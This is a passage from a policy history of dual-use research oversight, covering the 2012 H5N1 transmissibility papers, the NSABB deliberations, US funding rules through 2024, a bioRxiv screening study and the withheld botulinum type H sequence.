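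Some participants also argued that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the redacted details because the methods were not new. In November, Casadevall had used the same fact to support redaction, arguing that the work was easy to repeat. The two arguments are compatible if specialists can fill the gaps and other people cannot, but then redaction would have worked only against people with limited skills. Gottron and Shea noted that even a reader with the published methods would need more technical knowledge and skill to repeat the experiments.

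The WHO also had to protect an international agreement its member states had reached in 2011 after years of negotiation. Under it, countries would share influenza viruses, and those who received them would share the benefits. Both groups had obtained their original samples through a WHO network. In countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, officials could see redaction as a decision to withhold results from them. If they stopped sending samples, scientists everywhere would find it harder to track the virus.

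The consultation was a poor measure of opinion outside the field. Most participants were influenza researchers, and the WHO had asked them to find practical solutions and leave the wider debate for a later meeting. But the strength of their practical objections did not depend on who raised them, and the US government soon faced the same problems.

### The March meeting

After the Geneva meeting, NIH asked the board to review revised versions of the two manuscripts. The authors had added data and clarified some findings. Fouchier's paper now made clear that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), a presentation by the NIH official responsible for the board.

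The board met in closed session in Bethesda, Maryland, on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the new versions silently and later questioned Fouchier for about two hours. They also heard unpublished information on how the virus was changing in the field. Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave a classified briefing. Keim could not describe the briefing in detail, but he said it gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences.

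The board also now had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out any quick system for selective release. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told NPR, in a story republished by GBH (2012), that the government had earlier led members to believe such a system was possible.

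The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, "but not as currently written". Fouchier first had to make several scientific clarifications and leave out any additional information that would let someone construct an H5N1 virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals. Even the members who voted for publication therefore wanted some information withheld. Osterholm later revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further, unpublished result, so they had more than a hypothetical case in mind.

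### Were the data "immediately enabling"?

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the vote. The board supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. This test was more specific than the 2007 definition of DURC, which covers research that others could directly misapply but sets no time frame. Both papers still raised dual-use concerns, but those concerns were no longer enough to justify withholding the papers.

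The majority concluded that the data in the revised papers were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations described in them did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". His virus spread through the air and appeared as pathogenic as the natural strain he had started from, which was known to be highly pathogenic in people. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains, so an imitator would start from something milder. Keim compared Kawaoka's approach to the standard safety practice of testing a new property in a weakened microbe.

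The phrase "immediately enabling" covers both whether the virus in the paper was dangerous and whether a reader could soon make it. The reasons the two sides gave for disagreeing were almost entirely about how dangerous the virus was. They interpreted the same ferret results differently. The majority could point to the ferrets that survived airborne infection, and the minority to the ones that died after direct infection.

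David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data to convince him that the altered virus was less virulent than its parent. According to Keim, the uncertainty worried even the twelve who voted in favor.

Casadevall and Shenk (2012) observed that scientists usually settle disagreements by doing more experiments, but that more experiments could not settle this controversy. Some might have answered the narrower question of how lethal the airborne virus was, but the experiments most likely to answer that question could also have produced the information that the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out.

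The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publication. The majority thought knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and mammals and decide which vaccines to stockpile. It also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding health information and would cooperate less. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so looking for these particular mutations could distract from more important ones. It also argued that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

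Inglesby made a similar argument to the Senate, saying that few laboratories analyzed sequences from poultry in real time and that infected birds would be culled whatever mutations they carried. According to Gottron and Shea, Kawaoka himself suggested that looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for specific mutations. Fauci answered that basic research builds up knowledge gradually and does not need an immediate use. Inglesby agreed in general, but pointed out that supporters of the H5N1 work had claimed urgent practical benefits.

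The majority's reasoning was somewhat lopsided, because it looked mainly for harm that someone could cause soon but counted beneficial uses that, by its own account, needed more research. A board that weighed risks and benefits over the same period might have reached a different result on Fouchier's paper, though probably not on Kawaoka's.

### Why redaction failed

The vote shows that most members preferred full publication to none, but not that they had given up on redaction or that better evidence had convinced them their first recommendation was wrong. Relman and the other dissenters did not think the evidence had changed much. The loss of the middle option mattered a great deal to some other members. Keim and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have preferred to publish the papers with controlled access to certain data. The board never stated how much weight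 it gave to each of its reasons.

Export control was the most awkward obstacle, because research loses its exemption from export controls once the scientists accept limits on publishing it. Both groups had reluctantly accepted the board's advice to limit distribution, so American and Dutch controls applied while publication was on hold, and the scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. For the March meeting, the organizers needed special licences from both governments before the foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies afterwards.

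The agreement to restrict the papers had therefore made it illegal to share them, without a licence, with many of the people who were still supposed to receive them. Most of the health officials who dealt with H5N1 outbreaks lived outside the United States. Even a conversation inside the country could require a licence, because American law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national there as an export. Violations could lead to fines or imprisonment.

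Freedom-of-information laws created a different problem. Collins did not explain it publicly in any detail, but a health ministry that received the confidential methods might have to release them to anyone who filed a request.

Classification, the remedy in the 1985 directive, would not have helped much either. It would have kept the results from most of the scientists and officials who needed them. It would also have come very late, because Fouchier had already spoken in Malta and the manuscripts had passed through many hands. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the government should never have funded the work, said, "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified." He said that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak.

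Some of these obstacles came from a lack of preparation. The board had listed limited distribution as an option in 2007 and had asked the government to develop ways of communicating sensitive research, but officials had done little in response. Gottron and Shea thought the government might overcome the obstacles if it spent enough money. It already restricted access to some information and vetted researchers who wanted to handle the most dangerous pathogens.

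The H5N1 case is therefore good evidence that officials cannot improvise a system for limited sharing while two journals wait to publish. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system prepared in advance would have kept the details confidential, because nobody tried one.

### Osterholm's complaint

Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, with copies to his fellow members. Someone leaked it to the press. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarized it the next day. (Osterholm's own research center publishes CIDRAP News, though it reported NIH's reply at similar length.)

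Osterholm wrote that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He did not suggest a sinister motive, but thought officials had looked for a way out of a difficult situation when they should have weighed risks and benefits. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and had a stake in the decision. Nobody who ran H5N1 surveillance in affected countries was there to judge whether the data would help. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had heard, because it ignored rogue scientists, careless laboratories and extremists who might want to attack livestock farming.

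Patterson rejected the charge, writing that there was "no 'right answer'" towards which NIH had tried to steer the board, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She also said that she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and that her staff could find no comments from Osterholm, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She added that officials from the Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented the people who monitor H5N1, and that the board had discussed at length whether the data were enabling.

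Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite. Patterson, however, said that NIH had received no such suggestions.

Keim's Senate testimony is more useful than either letter because he conceded part of the complaint while defending the result. He agreed that the witness list was biased. The main speakers were the researchers themselves, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a colleague who worked with both groups. But he pointed out that board members criticized other scientists' data for a living and had plenty of time to ask hard questions.

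This is a reasonable answer about the scientific evidence but not about the intelligence briefing, as Keim himself recognized. Members had clearance for the "secret" level, but the supporting information was at a higher one, so they had to take the conclusions about the risk of misuse, the main question before them, "on faith". Keim thought the briefing greatly influenced individual members' decisions. Fauci trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know, but members still had no way to check the conclusions.

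The board's ties to NIH were also a problem. NIH had funded both studies, managed the board, and funded many members' research. Imperiale admitted that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in favoring publication of both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would punish members for their votes "preposterous". The arrangement gave outsiders grounds for suspicion, whether or not it changed anyone's vote. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin wrote to NIH and the White House to ask how they had reached their decisions.

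### Publication and the Dutch export licence

On 20 April 2012, NIH announced that the Secretary of Health and Human Services and Collins had accepted the board's new advice. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favored full publication. It published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's paper took longer because the Dutch government had a legal power that the American government lacked.

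The Netherlands applied European rules on the export of goods and information with military uses. On 7 March the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw the export licence as the only tool they had, according to slides for a 2015 meeting in Geneva posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

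Fouchier told NPR by email that once he formally submitted the revised manuscript to *Science*, the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish it. The Dutch government could not control an American journal, so it had to stop him before he submitted.

Fouchier argued that his work was basic scientific research, which the export rules exempt. He called the permit requirement censorship and did not want to set a precedent by applying. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported that on 17 April he still planned to submit the paper without a permit. He applied a week later, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). If he had submitted the paper without a permit, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch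 export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

The Dutch government granted the licence before the end of April, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June. The licence requirement delayed the paper by a few weeks but did not stop any of it from being published.

Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* explained that the ruling meant similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

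In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that decision. (UNODA's slides date the judgment to 22 June and Arms Control Law dates it to 15 July.) Without deciding whether the rule applied, the appeal court held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it. A scientist who complied therefore could not get a ruling on whether the rule applied, and might have to risk prosecution to get one.

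### The missing channel

The board's majority and minority agreed that there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with researchers and health officials who had a legitimate reason to see them, without publishing them to everyone. The board expected to see results "in the very near future" that would require such a system, and it urged the government to create one quickly. Patterson wrote in April that the government was still working on it.

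The board did not design the system, which left difficult questions unanswered. Gottron and Shea asked who would store the information and control access to it. Someone would have to assess both the researchers who needed the data immediately and those who applied years later. The system would also need penalties for people who passed the details on, and a rule for scientists who wanted to publish new experiments that used restricted data.

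The two journals drew opposite lessons from the dispute. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving restricted findings to those who needed them, but *Nature*'s editors announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from a paper or limiting who could read it. If the government built a channel for sharing restricted findings, it could not count on *Nature*, one of the world's leading journals, to use it.

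U.S. officials focused on identifying dangerous projects earlier, so that fewer disputes would start after a manuscript was written. On 29 March, while the board was still hearing evidence, the government released a new policy for reviewing research it funded.

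## 2012–2024: US oversight moves from manuscripts to experiments

American officials concluded from the H5N1 dispute, as the Fink committee had a decade earlier, that it is too late to start asking about misuse once a manuscript is finished. Gottron and Shea reported that NIH did not know the H5N1 results were dual-use until the two groups submitted their papers. Fauci told a National Academies meeting that research institutions should bear most of the responsibility, long before publication becomes an issue.

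Between 2012 and 2024 the government issued six main sets of rules that applied this lesson. All of them worked through federal funding, because the executive branch cannot control privately funded experiments without authority from Congress.

### The March 2012 policy

The four-page *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) covers unclassified life science research that federal agencies fund or conduct. Agencies first look for projects that involve any of 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola and the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. They then assess whether the work aims to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce, any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. The seven effects resemble the Fink committee's classes but also include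 making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent.

A project that meets both tests is DURC only if the agency finds that it also meets the definition, which officials had narrowed since 2007. The NSABB's version covered research that others could misapply to pose "a threat", while the government's requires "a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The imaginary paper about spotted ferns arguably met the first definition but would not meet the second.

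If a project is DURC, the agency weighs its risks and benefits and works with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks. They might change the experiment, add safety measures or test whether existing drugs still work. The agency has the most influence before it awards the grant, when it can make the plan a condition of funding. If the project is already funded and the terms cannot easily be changed, the agency must ask the institution to cooperate voluntarily.

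The plan can also cover how the researchers communicate their results, including the content, the timing and possibly the recipients. If these measures are not enough, the agency can request voluntary redaction, classify the research under the 1985 directive, or refuse or end funding. According to a footnote, restrictions on publication may trigger export controls, which had made the H5N1 papers so hard to share. The government could now raise the question of redaction at a better time, but it still had no better way to carry it out.

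The NSABB tried to say when restrictions would be justified. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), four attributes should prompt officials and scientists to consider restricting H5N1 results:

- the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm;
- the harm could occur soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
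- misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials.

The board did not settle whether a study had to show all four, and it accepted that each called for judgment. It also left others to design a system for controlled access.

In April 2012, Fauci reported the first count under the new policy at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 112-535*). His institute had checked 381 external grants and contracts and identified ten (about 2.6 percent) as DURC. Seven of the ten involved influenza, and the others involved anthrax, plague and botulism. The institute found none among 404 internal projects and 147 manuscripts. Inglesby suggested publishing anonymous accounts of the ten cases so that other scientists could learn what had caused concern and how the institute had responded.

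Reviewers may well have found the right ten, but the policy's list limited what they could find. The policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, but not the synthetic poliovirus, which was not a listed agent, and probably not the mousepox experiment. Gottron and Shea noted that the list left out many pathogens that the government treated as serious threats in other rules. Even a longer list would not have fully solved the mousepox problem, because nobody expected the result. To catch unexpected results, the policy had agencies check progress reports as well as proposals.

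### Conditions for funding H5N1 experiments

Influenza researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013. The next month, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for proposals that could be expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. In August, HHS extended the framework to the H7N9 bird flu virus, which had begun killing people in China. Gerald Epstein of the RAND Corporation compares the framework with its successors in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

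The March 2012 policy had treated research that could cause a pandemic like any other DURC, but the 2013 framework set stricter terms for it. A proposal had to meet all seven of the framework's conditions. Among other things, the virus had to be one that could arise through natural evolution, the research question had to matter greatly for public health, there had to be no safer way to answer it, and the researchers had to be able to manage the risks of accident and misuse. The department above the funding agency then reviewed the proposal, and the agency could not fund the research if the department rejected it.

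Epstein considers the condition about natural evolution the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, research on it protects people mainly from the virus the researchers have made, and the laboratory is the most likely source of an outbreak.

Another of the seven conditions required that the researchers expect to share their findings broadly. Officials therefore had to consider publication when deciding whether to fund an experiment. If they expected to want the paper redacted, the proposal failed the condition and they should not fund the experiment. This addressed the difficulties of 2012 as long as officials could predict the results.

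### Universities make the first assessment

The March 2012 policy assigned duties to funding agencies. In September 2014 the White House added a companion policy for the institutions that did the research, and it took effect a year later. Its *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* linked the announcement to recent laboratory accidents, although officials had published a draft of the policy in February 2013, before those accidents.

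The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains the procedure. The lead scientist must report any work with the 15 agents to an institutional review entity of at least five people, and must say whether it could produce any of the seven effects. The reviewers decide whether the work is DURC. The institution has 30 days to tell the government the result and, if the work is DURC, 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risks. The funding agency then has 60 days to approve a final plan. The institution must not let the DURC work proceed until the agency approves the plan, and must then review the plan at least once a year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding.

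The final policy gave scientists a larger role in the assessment than the draft had. Nine of the fourteen comments on this question supported the change, and two institutions with their own review systems said it improved understanding and compliance. Four opposed it, arguing that the judgment was subjective and that scientists lacked the expertise, which was also the objection to the board's 2007 framework. Universities could use their existing biosafety committees as reviewers, as the Fink committee had wanted.

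An institution that received federal money for life science research had to review all its work with the listed agents, including work that someone else paid for, so the policy covered some privately funded research in universities. Institutions without such money, including companies that took no federal grants, did not have to follow the policy, though officials "strongly encouraged" them to.

Officials had also asked whether the policy should cover computational (in silico) research on the 15 agents. Two commenters were in favor, and two wanted more guidance if it did. The government left this research out, along with weakened strains and work on individual genes from the listed agents. It said that the reviews would be new to many institutions and that it would reconsider the scope after seeing how they worked.

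### The funding pause

In 2014, leading US government laboratories had several embarrassing accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, somebody found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and H5N1 contaminated samples of a much milder bird flu. None of the accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they weakened the argument that the best laboratories could handle one safely.

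The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had quantitatively and credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. They added that research often produces unexpected results, so nobody could accurately weigh its risks and benefits in advance.

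On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause MERS and SARS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause applied to every federal agency, so projects could not avoid it by switching agencies. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause covered funding for experiments and set no new rules for publishing results.

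Officials had designed the pause with experiments like Fouchier's in mind, but it stopped work that NIH decided should continue. Collins later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

During the pause, the government held two symposia through the National Academies and paid a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. In its April 2016 analysis, Gryphon found too little reliable information about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect people, so it mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. These comparisons could show which experiments added most to the danger, but could not provide the absolute estimate of risk that the Cambridge group had hoped for.

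The NSABB used the analysis in its May 2016 recommendations, which proposed extra review only for experiments likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board did not name any pathogens, and reviewers would judge an experiment by its expected product, whatever the researchers had started with. Epstein considers this approach a significant advance because a list can only include agents somebody has already thought of.

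Some researchers objected that nobody can "reasonably anticipate" the properties of a virus that does not yet exist, and that if they could, they would not need the experiment. Epstein answers that preventing a dangerous experiment requires judging it beforehand. That is true, but it leaves open how confident a reviewer should be before sending a proposal for further review, and the rules that followed depended heavily on that threshold.

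### The 2017 framework

In January 2017 the White House told departments how to set up reviews that would let them end the pause. HHS issued its framework that December and resumed funding. No other department issued one, and the pause stayed in force for them.

The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which officials defined in nearly the same words as the NSABB. The starting material did not have to be a pandemic pathogen or even infect people. The definition excluded natural strains. It also excluded surveillance and the development and production of vaccines, although both kinds of work can change a pathogen. The NSABB had mentioned both as research that would not usually need extra review, and the White House turned them into exemptions.

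A funding agency such as NIH decided which proposals to refer to HHS. An HHS group with wider expertise then considered eight criteria, including scientific quality, safer alternatives, the institution's ability to respond to accidents, and whether the benefits justified the risks. The group could recommend changes to an experiment or oppose funding. Epstein says that under the White House guidance an agency could not fund a proposal that HHS had rejected, but The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* describes HHS's conclusions as nonbinding recommendations. HHS also wrote that reviewers would "consider" the criteria, whereas the White House had wanted proposals to satisfy all of them. Epstein did not know whether the new wording had affected any decision.

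The condition on communication also changed. Researchers now had to expect to communicate their results "responsibly", whereas in 2013 they had to expect to share them broadly. Officials had recognized that broad sharing might sometimes help someone misuse the work, and the new condition let them fund an experiment even if they thought some of its details should stay confidential. But a journal such as *Nature*, which had ruled out redaction, could still refuse to publish a paper without those details.

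### Four reviews in seven years

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework between 2018 and 2024. In 2018, it approved two that the pause had frozen, after asking for changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It funded only the parts of the third, submitted in 2019, that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. It turned down the fourth in 2024.

Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. He compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while fewer than one project a year was reviewed. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or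 most of the relevant research was going unreviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. The first seems quite plausible, since people often thought the category meant enhancing something that was already a pandemic pathogen, but it would still mean that the people responsible for spotting these projects did not know what to look for.

An NIH grant that supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology became the best-known example of how much depended on the decision to refer a project for review. Researchers there made hybrid bat coronaviruses and tested them in mice with a human receptor. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it made the grant conditional on the researchers stopping and reporting the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from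 the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The origin of the pandemic remains unresolved.

At a hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Paul used the term for research that made a virus more harmful in some way, while Fauci used it for research that required departmental review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to decide that the Wuhan work did not require that review, because the policy left much to judgment.

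The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). By then HHS had reviewed three projects, all referred by NIH. GAO's main criticism was that the words "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*), so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for the phrase and tell the public more about who carried out the reviews and what expertise they had (Congressional Research Service, *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*).

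HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these recommendations. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had still not carried them out as of December 2025. The report also found that HHS told other federal officials how many higher-risk projects it had and how it managed them, but did not share this more widely. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether the system works. Some HHS officials told GAO they would support releasing general information.

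The low count is also relevant to an older complaint, that agencies review research they want to fund. A separate departmental group made the assessment, but it saw only the projects the funding agency sent. A conflict of interest at NIH, or a different reading of "reasonably anticipated", could keep a project from reaching these more independent reviewers.

### The two tracks merge

By 2023 a scientist might have to follow two sets of rules, one for DURC, based on a list of agents, and one for enhanced pandemic pathogens, based on the expected result. The NSABB reviewed both and recommended a more unified system. It also thought the 2017 definition was too narrow. *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, in the Washington Examiner, reported the board's worry that reviewers could overlook important research if they considered only pathogens likely to be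 both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19 kills a small proportion of the people it infects, but can kill millions because it infects so many. The board also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

The White House adopted much of this in May 2024, in a single policy with two categories. Category 1 replaced the DURC rules and expanded their scope from 15 agents to many more, including all those on the government's select agent list, and from seven experimental outcomes to nine. Category 2 covered the group of pathogens in the 2017 framework, renamed "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", and lowered the threshold for disease severity to moderate.

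In both categories, the lead scientist made the first assessment, the institution checked it, and the funding agency decided whether to accept the risk-reduction plan. Category 2 proposals also needed a departmental review before an agency could fund them. The risk-reduction plans had to cover how researchers would communicate their results responsibly, but the government still had no general power to make a journal redact a paper.

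Epstein was surprised that the 2024 policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. The policy required the benefits of Category 2 research to justify its risks, but without that principle, officials could in theory approve creating a dangerous pathogen that would be very unlikely to arise in any other way, if they thought the knowledge was valuable enough.

The policy also returned to computational research, a question officials had put off in 2014. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee in silico research that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a new biological agent or toxin. A scientist who only built such a model did not need approval under either category. The rest of the policy depended on identifying an agent and an experiment, and a model that can propose many designs involves neither until someone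 chooses a design and makes it.

Agencies had until May 2025 to align their own rules with the merged policy. That month, an executive order required them to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The policy therefore had almost no time to produce results that anyone could evaluate.

### Private research and the cost of delay

None of the policies gave the government authority over a company that paid for its own experiments. In 2009 the federal government funded about 53 percent of basic research and 42 percent of applied research in the United States, across all fields, according to Gottron and Shea. Daniel Gerstein, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate in 2012 that private and foreign funding put much DURC outside direct government control. The White House acknowledged the gap in its 2017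 guidance and said the government should consider ways to oversee all relevant research. Such oversight would require new legislation, or new regulations under an existing law. Gottron and Shea noted that it would also raise enforcement questions and could make American companies less competitive.

Many scientists worried more about rules that already applied to them. Eight of the 18 comments on widening the 2014 policy predicted that it would harm research, but one institution expected no extra burden because it already reviewed a much broader range of work. At the Senate hearing, Inglesby supported the March 2012 policy but wanted the National Academies to study its combined effect with other regulations, so that scientists would not give up important work.

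The pause most clearly harmed the projects it stopped. The two that HHS approved in 2018 had waited more than three years. Whether the public lost much is harder to say. GAO found that research on enhanced pathogens had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Supporters of the research can fairly reply that basic research often takes longer than a few years to produce either. The government was partly responsible for the delay, since the NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016 and HHS did not resume funding until December 2017.

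### Screening bioRxiv

While officials concentrated on experiments, biologists increasingly posted papers on preprint servers before peer review. The journal editors who had promised in 2003 to look out for dangerous results might therefore see a paper only after it was public. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much DURC-related material appeared on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology.

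The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched them for agents, techniques and policy terms drawn from American and international control lists. This left 2,361 papers, and they kept the most recent 1,000. An AI model, GPT-4.1, scored each paper three times on 17 criteria, from 0 to 5. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

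The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, 114 of them on criteria for DURC. If the other filtered papers were similar, it would have flagged about 270 for DURC in the whole collection, or roughly one preprint in 200. That rate is far higher than journal editors had found in the 2000s, but the editors were judging whether a manuscript might be dangerous to publish, while the model was scoring how closely an abstract matched a description of a worrying topic. One flagged preprint concerned how bat coronaviruses might spill over into other species, an ordinary subject in public health.

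The study's checks do not settle how many flags were deserved. Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on 500 bioRxiv papers that contained none of their search terms and 500 papers from a server used mainly by physicists and computer scientists, and both groups scored close to zero. This shows that GPT-4.1 could tell pathogen research from other subjects, but not that it could tell dangerous pathogen research from the harmless kind. A second model gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also only moderately consistent with itself, reaching the usual minimum for exploratory work on eight of the 17 criteria and the standard for reliable conclusions on none. No large group of human experts checked the results.

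The researchers read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed dangerous details in a methods section or flagged a harmless summary. They also did not find out whether a university or funding agency had already reviewed the work, so a flagged paper could be one that the oversight system missed or one that reviewers had examined and cleared for publication.

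## 2013–2019: A withheld toxin sequence and the theory of information hazards

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two articles about a new type of botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison more potent than any other known substance, but left out the toxin's genetic sequence. No government agency had asked the journal to withhold it. This kind of redaction had proved impossible for the H5N1 papers.

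Stephen Arnon's laboratory at the California Department of Public Health found that bacteria from a baby with botulism made two toxins, one of a familiar type and one that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. Scientists knew of seven types, A to G, the last discovered in 1970, so Arnon's team called the new one type H. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* explained that the journal normally required authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database. It waived the rule because someone might use the sequence to make a toxin for which no treatment existed. The editors planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin was ready.

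One of the journal's outside reviewers disliked this plan. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the paper had little value without it and advised the authors to wait a year or two and publish everything. Fouchier, of the H5N1 dispute, also wondered why the authors had not waited for an antitoxin, asking the reporter Helen Branswell, "Why rush now?" The editors felt obliged to tell other scientists promptly. Waiting would have kept the attention hazard small, whereas publishing the redacted papers made it public that the available antitoxins could not stop this toxin.

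### Who decided, and who could see the data

Arnon proposed the redaction and the editors accepted it. In an editorial, they wrote that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without the sequence. The Department of Health and Human Services denied this. Writing on its behalf, Korch (2014) said in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or block them, and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department had told reporters that it acted at the request of federal agencies, but later admitted this was wrong.

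Federal officials had wanted the bacterial strain so they could test whether stockpiled antitoxins worked against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011. Officials from several agencies asked again when they met Arnon in May 2012, and that September an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he would "declare defeat" unless Arnon was prepared to share it. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers appeared.

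Arnon also turned down other botulinum researchers. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence several times, and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel would have settled for part of the sequence, which laboratories needed to recognize patients poisoned by the new toxin. NPR reported that the editors, replying to a critical letter in the journal, said they had never meant to keep the data from reputable scientists and had expected Arnon to share it. But they had set up no procedure for sharing, which left the choice to Arnon, whose findings the other laboratories wanted to check.

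Arnon worked for a state agency, so anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act. A similar difficulty had come up in the H5N1 case. He also worried about hackers. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

### The antitoxin that already worked

Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years, doubted that type H was a new type. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), he pointed out that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the California team's experiments, which suggested to him that the toxin was a hybrid of known types.

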